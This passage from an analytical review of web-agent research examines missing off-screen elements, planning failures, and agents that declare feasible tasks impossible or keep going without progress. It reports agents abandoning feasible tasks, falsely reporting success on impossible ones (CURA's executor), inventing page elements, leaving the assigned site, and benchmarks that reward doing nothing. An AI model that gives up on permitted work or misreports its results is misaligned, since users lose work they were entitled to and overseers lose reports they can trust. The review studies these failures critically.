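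Full-page text also leaves out evidence on other pages. Huang and colleagues tested AgentOccam and one other program on questions that required at least two web pages, so reading all of the first page was not enough to answer them.

Another approach lets the model decide whether to scroll but shows it where it can. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model, Hagasu, to find the scrollable areas in a screenshot and draw numbered boxes around them. They gave three agents 18 phone tasks that each required at least one swipe, and ran every task three times. With the boxes, average success rose from 64.8% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna improved the most, from 50.0% to 70.4%.

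The boxes helped less with individual decisions. On 245 recorded steps, nine models recognised that a swipe was needed 46.0% of the time without boxes and 53.9% with them. Their success at recognising when to click fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.5%. Hagasu finds only 78.5% of scrollable areas, but hand-drawn boxes did not improve on its swipe score. With hand-drawn boxes, the models recognised 52.6% of the needed swipes and missed nearly half.

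The program can also check possible actions against the page before the agent takes one. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that learn procedures on a website and reuse them after the site changes. The paper's method ranks possible actions by whether the current page supports them, and average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The tested changes were redesigned pages, altered page code and pop-ups that blocked the page, so this result doesn't show how well the method handles off-screen elements.

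A plain note telling the model that the page continues would be simpler, but it may not be enough. Han's program sometimes reported that the last action had caused "no detectable change". In a test on ten tasks where the agent was stuck in a loop, the model mentioned these notes in its reasoning but repeated the action anyway, and all ten tasks still failed. Unlike those notes, a note about unseen content suggests something new to try, but the model could still ignore it.

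Han also gave the agent a find_text command, which works like Ctrl+F in a browser. The model supplies text, and the program scrolls the next match into view, checking embedded frames if the main page has none. The command doesn't return any text, so the model still has to read the answer from the screenshot. One task that had failed after 40 steps succeeded in 12 with find_text.

That is a single task, and the competition results add little evidence. Han's score rose from 31 to 41 out of 100 in the submission that introduced find_text, but Han attributes about seven of those ten points to the agent finishing more tasks before the time limit. The command also helps only when the model uses it. When Han replaced a general suggestion to use it with a definite rule, the number of tasks in which the model used it rose only from two to three out of six.

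A text search can also miss an element that is on the page. An agent that searches for "Add to Cart" will find nothing if the button reads "Add to Basket" or shows only a picture of a trolley. A failed search is stronger evidence of absence than not seeing the button on screen, because the search covers the whole loaded page, but the agent should still try another wording.

### The cost of longer inputs

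Giving the model more of each page slows it down and can make it less accurate. When Shen and colleagues doubled the maximum input from about 32,000 to 65,000 tokens, the model took roughly four times as long to respond. However, their 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate in this test, choosing exactly the right element in 31.4% of cases, up from 29.3%.

Doubling the input produced only a small gain because the target was missing less often, but the model chose correctly less often when it was present. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on cases where the input contained the target fell from 38.7% to 36.2%. Dividing the overall score by this accuracy gives the share of cases in which the target was present, which implies that the share of missing targets fell from about 24% to 13%. Shen and colleagues suggest that having twice as many options made the choice harder, and that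 the way the model tracks positions in long text may also have contributed.

Gou and colleagues cite earlier work in which page code took up to ten times as many tokens as a screenshot. But screenshots can also use many tokens. Han's agent used about 10,600 input tokens per step, mostly because the program sent the five latest screenshots again each time, and a run of 100 tasks cost about $170–230.

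Remedies that add information can slow an agent down. Hagasu made each phone task take an average of 49 seconds longer, an increase of more than half. Its effect on token use varied by model. The two Qwen models used fewer tokens with the boxes, because they finished in enough fewer steps to offset the extra input. GPT-6-Luna took more steps and used about 17% more input tokens.

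## How does planning before acting turn one missing element into a failed task?

Many web agents divide the work between a planner, which splits the task into subgoals, and an executor, which turns each subgoal into clicks and typing. Later subgoals usually depend on earlier ones, so a button the executor can't find may block everything that follows. Whether the task then fails depends largely on what information the planner receives. Some designs report only that no action was possible, while others give the planner the current page so it can try another route. One agent's success rate rose from 43.6% to 53.9% when its planner wrote a new plan after every action instead of one plan at the start.

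### Following one subgoal

Suppose the subgoal is "click Add to Cart" and the button is just below the visible part of the page. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes how a planning agent would handle this. The planner lists the subgoals in order, and the executor takes some actions towards the current one. A checker, also a language model, then checks whether the subgoal's intended effects are in place. If they are, the agent moves to the next subgoal. If not, the executor can try again or the planner can write a new plan.

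Many agents also shorten the list of elements before choosing one, because the code of a modern page can reach 100,000 tokens. *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its planner only a screenshot. The planner writes an instruction such as "Find the destination field", and a language model turns this into weighted keywords. A short program scores every interactive element on the page by how well its text and labels match the keywords, then passes the top 20 to the model that makes the final choice.

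This filter reads the whole page's code, so it can find an Add to Cart button below the visible part of the page, but only if the planner's output mentions the button. If the planner treats the product as not for sale because the screenshot shows no button, the search never runs. When the page has no such button, the filter still passes on the best matches, however poor, so the shortlist might contain "Add to Wish List" and "Add to Compare" with no warning that the right button is missing.

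When the instruction was correct, the filter raised the share of steps on which the agent chose the right element from 46.8% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues measured this on recorded steps that each had a target element, so the result doesn't show how the agent handles a missing one.

| Stage | What a missing Add to Cart button can produce | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A subgoal that assumes a button the planner hasn't seen | Nothing yet |
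| Choose candidates | A shortlist without the button | Usually nothing |
| Ground | "None", or a similar button such as Add to Wish List | At most that there was no match |
| Act | An error, an unchanged page, or a click on the wrong button | The result of the action, if the program passes it on |
| Check | A verdict that the subgoal failed, or a mistaken verdict that it succeeded | The verdict, sometimes with a reason |
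| Replan | A different route, or the same subgoal again | The current page and the history of the run |

Clicking a similar button can do more damage than returning "None", because the click goes through and nothing looks wrong until the check. The check isn't fully reliable. When Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of their checker's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 41.

### What SeeAct does with "None"

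SeeAct, a web agent from 2024, shows how information about a missing element gets lost. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Daniel Röder and colleagues measured its accuracy at each stage. SeeAct uses a ranking model to pick the 50 elements on the page most relevant to the task, then divides them into sections by position. For each section, a model uses the screenshot to describe the best next action in words. Another model call matches that description to one of the section's elements or returns "None". SeeAct then carries out the first result that isn't "None".

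If a page has four sections and the Add to Cart button is in the second, the model should ideally return a click on the button for that section and "None" for the other three. Each section is handled without access to the results from the others. The model can click, type or select an option, but it can't scroll, since the sections are meant to cover the whole page.

Röder and colleagues tested six models on 490 actions from 90 recorded tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. They also tried replacing the "first usable result" rule with a model that compares all the usable results.

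| What the agent got right | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| The target was among the elements the model named as relevant | 74.4% |
| The model described an action on the target | 70.2% |
| The matched element, action and any typed text were all correct | 62.9% |
| The first usable result was correct | 48.8% |
| The result chosen by a model was correct | 54.3% |

The original selection rule lowered SeeAct's score by 14 percentage points. In those cases, SeeAct had produced the right action from the section containing the target but chose a different action from another section.

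Each section without the target tests how a model responds to a missing element. GPT-4o produced an average of 1.93 usable actions per page from four sections. At most one could have come from the section with the target, so the model must have proposed an action in at least 31% of the other three sections. When Röder and colleagues had the models choose from a lettered list of elements, the same calculation gives at least 57% for GPT-4o and at least 83% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

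In a manual review of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors, about half were reasonable actions that differed from the recorded one, such as using the search bar instead of a filter. Even so, the models often chose something to click in a section where they should have done nothing. Hu and colleagues saw the same tendency in newer models on phone apps.

A "None" is also ambiguous. The model may have decided that nothing in the section was useful, or it may have described an element that wasn't among the candidates. SeeAct discards both results, even though an agent that wants an Add to Cart button and can't match it should probably look further.

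If every section returns "None", the selection rule has nothing to choose from. Röder and colleagues don't specify what SeeAct does next. Their test scored single actions on recorded pages, so an empty result counted as wrong whatever came next. On a live site, the program could prompt the model again, load more of the page, go back or end the run. If it ended the run, the task would fail because of a rule in the code, even though no model had classified the task as impossible.

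### When the plan is already right

A good plan doesn't prevent these failures. Aghzal and colleagues gave agents human-written plans, with three subgoals on average, for 104 live-website tasks from Pan and colleagues' key-node benchmark. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, finished every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and completed 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%.

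An executor can complete most subgoals and still score this low on whole tasks. If a task has three independent subgoals, an executor that completes each one 73% of the time will finish all three only 39% of the time.

The executor usually failed by continuing to act without making progress. The page did not change after 34.2% of GPT-5-nano's actions, and the model repeated the same action more than three times in 10.4% of failures. In one run, the executor had to find deals for the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. It tried to select the park from a menu, received an error, reopened the menu and tried again, failing three times in the published excerpt. The checker correctly reported that the park "was never successfully selected", which is much more useful to a planner than "None".

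The actions that Aghzal and colleagues list don't include scrolling. Their larger set of actions includes a Google search and a command to go to an address, and the executor often used these when it was stuck. As a result, 16.7% of its actions took place outside the assigned website, and 32.0% of the addresses it tried didn't work. An agent that can't find a button may therefore leave the site and keep working.

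With a smaller set of basic actions, the errors changed. The model's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out the element it wanted, but only 2% of the time when it had to choose from a numbered list. With the list, however, it tended to choose arbitrarily if unsure. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving the executor a way to signal uncertainty or request a new plan. The executor could then report "I can't find Add to Cart" instead of having to click something or end the task.

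A planner can also prepare for a missing element. A plan in ordinary language for the Six Flags task included an instruction to look under Tickets or Prices if there was no Deals section. A plan in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before and after each step, had three short steps and no alternative.

Fallbacks like this can count against a plan when it is evaluated. Aghzal and colleagues compared generated plans with human ones and counted extra steps as "unmatched", including an instruction to search again if no suitable result appeared. In ordinary-language plans, 29.4% of steps were unmatched, compared with 15.4% in PDDL plans. The PDDL plans also worked better, almost as well as the human ones, but this may be because they were shorter and depended less on guesses about the page. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fallbacks are harmful.

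### What a new plan can fix

After a subgoal failed, Aghzal and colleagues allowed one round of replanning. The planner received the old plan, the history of actions and information about the failure. It first assessed whether the old plan could be saved, then wrote either the remaining steps or a new plan. Their charts show that GPT-5-nano completed more subgoals and tasks after this round, an improvement they describe as substantial, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

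The new plans resembled the human ones less. The share of human steps missing from PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, though part of this may be because the planner is prompted to leave out completed steps. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that planners write more workable plans once they have explored the site. But replanning also gives the agent more attempts, so retrying the old plan might have produced some of the same gain.

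In *PLAN-AND-ACT*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) went further and replanned after every action. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a planner and another as an executor, then tested them on WebArena-Lite. The table shows results for their best-trained executors.

| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Not trained for the job | 23.6% |
| Trained, with one plan at the start | 43.6% |
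| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each plan and action | 57.6% |

Using an untrained planner gave worse results than using no planner. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that its plans didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. Replanning improved the best fixed-plan result by ten percentage points, or 17 tasks.

In one of their examples, the task was to find how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The executor searched a map for "Library at CMU" and got "No results found". With a fixed plan, the next step would have been to choose a library from an empty list. Given this message, the replanner instead changed the search to "Library near CMU".

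The new plan's last step was to identify the closest library and report it, although the user had asked for a walking time. A planner that repeatedly rewrites its instructions can gradually change the goal. The example ends with the second search, so it shows recovery from an empty result but not a completed task.

Fixed plans also failed when they searched for an inexact product name. In a shop's administration site, the planner searched for "Chloe tank" and missed a product called "Chloe plastic tank", which a search for "chloe" would have found. Erdogan and colleagues generated 5,000 extra training plans to address this and other common failures. The success rate with a fixed plan rose from 39.4% to 43.6%, so training a planner to handle such problems can help even without replanning.

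The instructions for producing training plans kept scrolling out of the plans. They labelled "Scroll down to find the 'Contact Us' button and click it" a bad step and "Locate the 'Contact Us' button and click it" a good one. This keeps the plan short, but the executor must work out that "locate" may mean scrolling.

Frequent replanning can make up for this. In another example, the agent had to report the number of orders in each month of 2022. The planner broke "analyze the report" into smaller steps, recorded the visible figures in each new plan, and had the executor scroll for the rest. The final answer still contained an error, as the executor reported five orders for November when the last plan had recorded 11.

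The gain from replanning can't be credited entirely to handling missing elements, because the planner also used each new plan to carry figures forward and interpret pages it hadn't seen at the start. Erdogan and colleagues found that the fixed-plan agent struggled most with tasks that required this kind of interpretation. Replanning after every action is slow, so they suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

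*WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that can still finish its task after a failed match. Before any tasks begin, a program explores each website and builds a map of its pages. During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, the program retrieves the 30 closest screenshots, and a model chooses one or returns "None". The browser goes straight to the chosen page. If the model returns "None", the agent continues from the current page with ordinary clicks and typing.

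With GPT-4o, this agent completed 49.9% of WebArena tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam. On multi-site tasks, the scores were 50.0% and 25.0%. The comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the handling of "None". The map also takes more than five hours to build for the GitLab site, and it locates only pages, so the agent still has to find Add to Cart after reaching the right product page.

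### Planning everything from the first page

An agent that plans the whole task at the start has to guess what later pages contain. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Orit Shahnovsky and Rotem Dror compared such an agent with one that chooses a single action at a time. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini and were tested on all 812 WebArena tasks. The planning agent wrote its plan based on the first page, then saw that plan at every step, along with instructions to adapt if something unexpected happened.

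The step-by-step agent completed 38.4% of tasks and the planning agent 36.3%, a difference of about 17 tasks. These totals are doubtful because the paper's success rates for the individual sites are all below 13%, and those can't average to 38%.

The difference is larger in the agents' action records. The step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the steps that a person had taken on the same task, and the planning agent carried out 58%. The planning agent also took more steps, an average of 20 compared with 15 for the step-by-step agent and about eight for people.

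One task asked for the time needed to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The planning agent left out the step of switching the map to walking directions. A person looking at the page could see that walking wasn't selected, but the agent had written its plan before reaching that page. A plan can therefore omit an element the task needs, as well as include one that isn't there.

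After leaving the human route, the planning agent returned to it in 31% of cases and the step-by-step agent in 36%. The difference is small, and both agents usually failed to recover.

Shahnovsky and Dror looked separately at 96 tasks whose answers had several parts. The program cut off 28 of the planning agent's runs and 24 of the step-by-step agent's. These cutoffs are the "early stops" mentioned earlier, which include runs that reached the step limit.

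A rule against invalid actions can end a run even when the agent responds correctly to an off-screen element. In one task, the planning agent decided to scroll down and wrote "scroll [direction=down]". The program accepted only "scroll [down]", so it recorded the action as "None" and the page didn't move. The agent's prompt listed the command with "direction=", so the agent may have copied that form. In another run, the agent wrote the scroll command in the accepted form and the program still recorded "None".

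The agent had already decided to scroll, though someone reading only the final result might conclude that it had failed to look further. Changing its reasoning therefore wouldn't help. The program would need to accept both forms of the command or return a clear error message.

### How a small quitting rate adds up

Even an agent that rarely gives up can fail many long tasks, because quitting at any one step fails the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step has a 20% chance of needing an off-screen element, and the agent quits in 30% of those cases. The agent then has a 6% chance of quitting at each step (0.20 × 0.30) and about a 54% chance of completing all ten steps without quitting (0.94¹⁰).

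The 20% matches the share of targets outside the first block of the page in Gou and colleagues' recordings. The 30% is only an illustration. The result is an upper limit on success, because wrong clicks, loops and misread text will make some of the remaining runs fail.

| Chance of quitting when the element is off-screen | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
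| 10% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 30% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| 50% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and carry the same risk, but real tasks vary. If half of the tasks never need an off-screen element and the other half need one on 40% of steps, the average is still 20%, but about 64% of ten-step runs survive. The failures are concentrated in tasks on long pages.

If a replanner recovers half of the runs that would otherwise have ended, the risk at each step falls from 6% to 3%, and the chance of surviving ten steps rises from 54% to 74%. The planner must receive control before the run ends, but an executor that can issue the stop action by itself may end the run before the planner can respond.

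The same arithmetic applies to agents without a separate planner, since they also have to complete every step. A planner adds risk when it commits to elements it hasn't seen or when the executor can't report what went wrong. It also offers some protection, because a checker can test whether an explicit subgoal, such as "add the chocolate bars to the cart", has been met.

### How much of this is giving up?

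Most of the measured failures are other kinds of execution error. When the WebNavigator agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.7% of its failures happened after it had reached the right page, because it gave a wrong answer, used the wrong format, missed a condition or misjudged whether it had finished. Another 12.4% came from a "None" result or a wrong choice of page, 9.1% from running out of steps, and the rest from faults in the benchmark. If the agent reached the product page and quit because it didn't see the button, that run would probably fall into the 58.7%, but the published categories don't separate such runs.

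An agent can stop too soon even without a separate planning stage. The clearest example in *WebNavigator* involves the simpler agent used for comparison. The task was to show a route from Allentown, Pennsylvania, to the home of a customer named Amanda Kim. Her address was in the shop's administration site, and the route had to come from a map site. The agent, which had no map of either site and chose one action at a time, ended the run early.

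Shahnovsky and Dror's data come closest to a count of such failures. On 96 tasks that each required several correct items in the answer, the planning agent's result was "N/A" in 20 cases and the step-by-step agent's in 17. Both agents' prompts kept WebArena's instruction to answer "N/A" when a task is impossible. Most or all of these tasks should have been feasible, since Shahnovsky and Dror selected them for their several-part answers. They nevertheless treat the "N/A" results as legitimate because WebArena contains some impossible tasks.

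If every "N/A" meant the agent had declared a feasible task impossible, the false-impossible rate was about 21% for the planning agent and 18% for the step-by-step agent. The true rates may be lower, since the paper defines "N/A" as runs with no final answer. The agents differed by only three tasks, too few to show that planning in advance made giving up more common.

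## What happens when agents are told that some tasks are impossible?

Telling a web agent that it may declare a task impossible helps it recognise impossible tasks, but can also lead it to abandon tasks it could have finished. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 completed 11.70% of tasks with such an instruction and 14.41% without it. Newer agents rarely abandon feasible tasks in the few studies that report this error, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

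### One sentence in the WebArena prompt

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, on all 812 WebArena tasks. They ran each model with and without the sentence in the prompt telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. The table shows success rates for agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action, and for the students who tried a sample of 170 tasks.

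| | "N/A" sentence | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| GPT-4 | No | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 8.75% | 6.44% | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.16% | 6.06% | 8.33% |
| Students | Yes | 78.24% | 77.30% | 100% |

The percentages in the table fit a benchmark with 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones, so GPT-4's false-impossible rate of 54.9% with the sentence means it wrongly gave up on about 426 tasks. Yet it completed only 34 more feasible tasks when the sentence was removed. GPT-4 may have failed most of the others in some different way, or it may have kept giving up without the instruction. Zhou and colleagues don't report a false-impossible rate for the second prompt, so the results don't show which happened. GPT-4 could still give up without the instruction, since it correctly rejected 16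 of the 36 impossible tasks and explained why they couldn't be done.

GPT-3.5 did better with the sentence about impossible tasks, recognising 18 more of them and completing three more feasible tasks. Without the sentence, it tended to make up answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps. The instruction's effect therefore varies, even on the same tasks.

The students had largely the same guidelines as the agents, including the option of declaring a task impossible. They completed 77.30% of the feasible tasks, so they gave up on at most about 23%. Having that option hurt their performance much less than it hurt GPT-4's.

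### When the instruction would have paid off

The overall success rate is an average of the rates on feasible and impossible tasks, weighted by how common each kind is. If u is the share of impossible tasks, GPT-4's results with the sentence give:

11.70 = 8.63(1 − u) + 77.78u

Telling GPT-4 that some tasks were impossible raised its success rate on those tasks by 33.3 percentage points and lowered its success rate on feasible tasks by 4.4 points. Only 4.4% of the tasks were impossible, so the gain added about 1.5 points to the overall score, while the loss took away about 4.2. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 more impossible tasks and 34 fewer feasible ones.

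The instruction's 33.3-point gain on impossible tasks would have offset its 4.4-point loss on the other tasks if about 12% of tasks were impossible. On a benchmark with a larger share of impossible tasks, GPT-4 should have scored higher with the instruction than without it.

This figure assumes that success rates would stay the same as the mix of tasks changed, and that the benchmark's labels are right. It is also imprecise, because the gain on impossible tasks was measured on only 36 tasks. Chance variation in that gain alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 26%. Zhou and colleagues also used a setting that makes the model's choices more random, so another run could have given somewhat different results.

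The calculation also counts every task equally, but a made-up phone number may harm a user more than a feasible task left undone. If failing an impossible task is at least 2.8 times as bad as failing a feasible one (34 ÷ 12), the sentence was worth including even in WebArena.

A stronger agent loses more by giving up, because it could have completed more of the tasks it abandons. The best agents on WebArena-Pro complete 62.3% of feasible tasks. If such an agent wrongly abandoned 7% of feasible tasks at random, a low rate by 2023 standards, it would lose about 4.4 percentage points, as much as GPT-4 lost in 2023.

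### Why benchmarks include impossible tasks

People sometimes ask for things that a website can't provide. One WebArena task asks for the contact number of a shop whose site doesn't list one. Other tasks are impossible because the user lacks permission or the site lacks the necessary function. Zhou and colleagues took the idea of including impossible tasks from question-answering tests that include unanswerable questions. They wanted to see whether agents would avoid unfounded claims.

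Impossible tasks can expose behaviour that ordinary tasks hide. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any reported success on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut, because the task has no valid solution. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that invented page elements, filled in the wrong fields, skipped steps they couldn't carry out, or reported success too early, even when they could see evidence of a problem.

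An agent can earn points on the impossible tasks without doing any work. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything in WebArena would score 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% that Zhou and colleagues recorded for text-bison-001, a Google model. Of GPT-4's 95 successes with the "N/A" sentence, 28 were on impossible tasks.

The incentive is stronger in parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop. *AnyAct* (2026), which uses 198 of the benchmark's tasks, reports that an agent gets one point on an impossible task if its final action is "FAIL" and zero otherwise. Of those 198 tasks, 21 are impossible, including 10 of the 26 that involve the image editor GIMP. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 11% overall and 38% on GIMP.

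Scoring can reward inaction even when no tasks are labelled impossible. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the right response to some requests is to change nothing, such as a request for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

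*AgentAbstain* (2026) reduces this problem by pairing tasks where the agent should act with tasks where it should hold back, and scoring both decisions together. An agent that always stops then fails the half of the test where it should have acted.

### How reliable the labels are

An agent that gives up on a task labelled feasible may be right, because the label may be wrong. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed the WebArena tasks that three newer agents had all failed, excluding those on the map site, and found faulty annotations or scoring in 134 of them, or about 20% of all the tasks outside the map site. Even if all 134 had been impossible tasks labelled feasible, and GPT-4 had correctly given up on every one, it would still have given up wrongly on more than a third of feasible tasks.

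Most benchmark faults probably don't make a task impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs from five benchmarks and attributed 4.7% of the failures to broken tasks. None of the 23 WebArena failures in the audit were attributed to broken tasks, although the scorer had rejected acceptable work in five of them.

Tasks can also be wrongly labeled impossible. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by OSWorld's developers at XLANG Lab, reports that agents found ways to do some tasks marked impossible. For example, an agent could change the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension. The report also gives the example of downloading an image, which is possible on the computer but not from inside GIMP. Tasks marked impossible in OSWorld are often impossible only with the program the user named.

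Feasibility can also change over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, reviewed OSWorld's 361 tasks and found that about 8% are impossible by design and about 10% contain serious errors. About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, where a redesign or a missing page could make a feasible task impossible.

### How newer agents do

The most complete recent figures come from *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent that checks whether a task is feasible before starting it. The agent ran on OSWorld, with Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus in three roles: a "gate" that investigates whether the task can be done, a planner that sets milestones, and an executor that carries them out.

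The gate can look through files, run commands, inspect windows and search the web. Its prompt requires it to confirm that any files or hardware in the task exist, look for restrictions in the user's wording, and check for a complete route through the program's menus and buttons. It must also report its findings with its verdict. If the gate runs out of turns, which happened on 14 tasks, the agent treats the task as feasible and goes ahead.

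The gate rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the roughly 334 feasible ones. The executor never declared a task impossible, so the agent's overall false-impossible rate was zero. With that many feasible tasks, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%.

On the seven impossible tasks that the gate missed, the executor took an average of 31 steps and then reported success every time. Each miss cost about 37 cents in model use, compared with less than one cent for a correct rejection.

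False reports of success were common on the other tasks too. Of the agent's 71 failures, 64 ended with one. In one run the executor wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", then reported that it had finished. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

Conflicting instructions in the executor's prompt may be partly responsible. One passage tells the executor to declare failure as soon as it judges a task infeasible. A later passage reserves that command for technical breakdowns and says the gate has already determined whether the task is feasible. An executor that follows the later passage may report success on a task it couldn't complete.

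Kumar and colleagues conclude instead that greater capability removed the executor's willingness to report trouble. They compare it with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model that admitted failure in 142 of 361 runs. But the weaker model claimed success in 214 runs and reached the step limit in the other 147, so most of its admissions probably came when it ran out of steps and are weak evidence of its willingness to give up.

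A second OSWorld study suggests that some current agents can recognise impossible tasks without a gate. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a test on 50 tasks, 14 of them impossible. The researchers removed the agent's feasibility gate, the rules that the gate supplied about each program, and a description of the computer's initial state. The agent still declared all 14 impossible tasks infeasible. It failed three of the 36 feasible tasks, including at least one that it wrongly declared impossible.

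This test is the closest recent counterpart to the WebArena experiment, but it isn't a replication. The agent could declare a task infeasible in both versions, so the test shows the effect of removing help in judging feasibility, not of removing permission to stop. The test also removed three kinds of help at once.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did much worse on impossible tasks, though it tested agents that call software tools instead of operating a browser. The researchers ran three strong models on feasible tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% were.

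The prompt required each model to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if they weren't, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6%, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Going ahead used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

Pairs of models working as planner and executor did much better, going ahead with only 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner detects a missing tool because it first has to work out what the task requires. But they tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that stopped every time would get a perfect score.

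Cheng and colleagues also don't report how often single models stopped on feasible tasks. The two models that were best at stopping on impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, had the lowest success rates on the original feasible tasks, at 51.1% and 50.1%. The other seven scored between 56.5% and 59.6%. Unnecessary stopping could explain some of that difference, though the models may also differ in how well they use tools.

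| Study and agent | Impossible tasks missed | Feasible tasks declared impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 with the "N/A" sentence | 22% (8 of 36) | 54.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 without it | 56% (20 of 36) | Not reported |
| Kumar and colleagues, qwen3.7-plus with a gate | 26% (7 of 27) | 0% |
| *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, without its gate | 0% (0 of 14) | At least 3% (1 of 36) |
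| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | Not reported |

### Asking for evidence

WebArena's "N/A" instruction requires only that the agent believe the task is impossible, so an agent that has looked at one screen can meet this condition as easily as one that has searched the whole site. Cheng and colleagues' prompt requires slightly more, since the model has to name the missing tool. Kumar and colleagues' gate has to investigate first and report what it found, and the agent continues if the investigation is inconclusive.

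The gate's record on feasible tasks is far better than GPT-4's, but the two results involve different models, tasks, tools and instructions. No study in the table tests the same model on the same tasks with both kinds of instruction. Asking for evidence seems sensible, but its effect on false-impossible rates is still unmeasured.

Some of the gate's instructions would also be risky on the web. They closely follow OSWorld's definition of an impossible task and treat the need for a creative workaround as a sign that a task is infeasible, but a web agent often needs to try another route when the first fails, as in the VisualWebArena forum task.

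ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a revised version of WebArena, replaces the single "N/A" answer with separate codes for cases such as "not found", "permission denied" and "action not allowed". The agent must also explain what failed. The paper, *WebArena Verified*, reports that the revision's corrections reduced the number of successes wrongly scored as failures by about 11% for one agent. It doesn't report how often agents wrongly call a possible task impossible.

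These codes should make it easier to count how often agents give up. An agent that overlooked an off-screen button would probably report "not found", so reviewers would know which runs to check. But the agent can still choose that code without scrolling.

An agent can confirm that a tool is missing more easily than it can confirm that a button is missing. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the model had the complete list of tools in its input, so any tool not on the list was unavailable. A web agent usually sees only part of a site. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) proposes that an agent should stop and report a conflict when the interface doesn't support the user's instruction. If the agent judges what the interface supports from one screen, it could stop whenever the button it needs is further down the page.

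An agent can wrongly conclude that a task is impossible even when its evidence is accurate. The agent without a gate declared one feasible task impossible after checking for two photo-processing programs, darktable and RawTherapee, and correctly finding that neither was installed. It had ruled out only two ways of doing the task, which earlier runs had completed.

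## Does making an agent keep going raise its success rate?

Making an agent keep going can raise its success rate if the extra actions show it something new. In one test on WebArena, asking an agent to reconsider whenever it tried to finish raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Training an agent on gradually longer runs added eight or nine percentage points on two benchmarks. Allowing long runs from the start of training worked much less well, and on live websites it left the agent worse than an untrained one. Developers also instruct agents to persist, but the gain OpenAI reports from such instructions comes from coding tasks.

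### Why a larger budget is not enough

A larger step budget lets an agent take more actions but doesn't keep it from giving up early. A persistence policy is a rule, prompt or training method that makes an agent try further actions before it may stop.

| How the run goes wrong | Effect of a larger budget | Effect of a persistence policy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops while untried actions remain | None | May rescue the run |
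| The budget runs out while the agent is making progress | May rescue the run | None |
| The agent repeats itself until the budget runs out | A longer loop | None, unless the policy requires something new |

Gan and colleagues' agent failed mostly by repeating itself, which may be why raising its limit from 15 steps to 25 barely changed its results.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on WebArena tasks with a limit of five steps. In testing, they allowed it to act for much longer, but it often stopped prematurely.

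### Telling the agent to persist

The simplest persistence policy is a sentence in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model from April 2025, recommends three reminders for every agent. The first is to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end its turn only when it is sure the query is resolved. The second is to look things up instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, is to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards.

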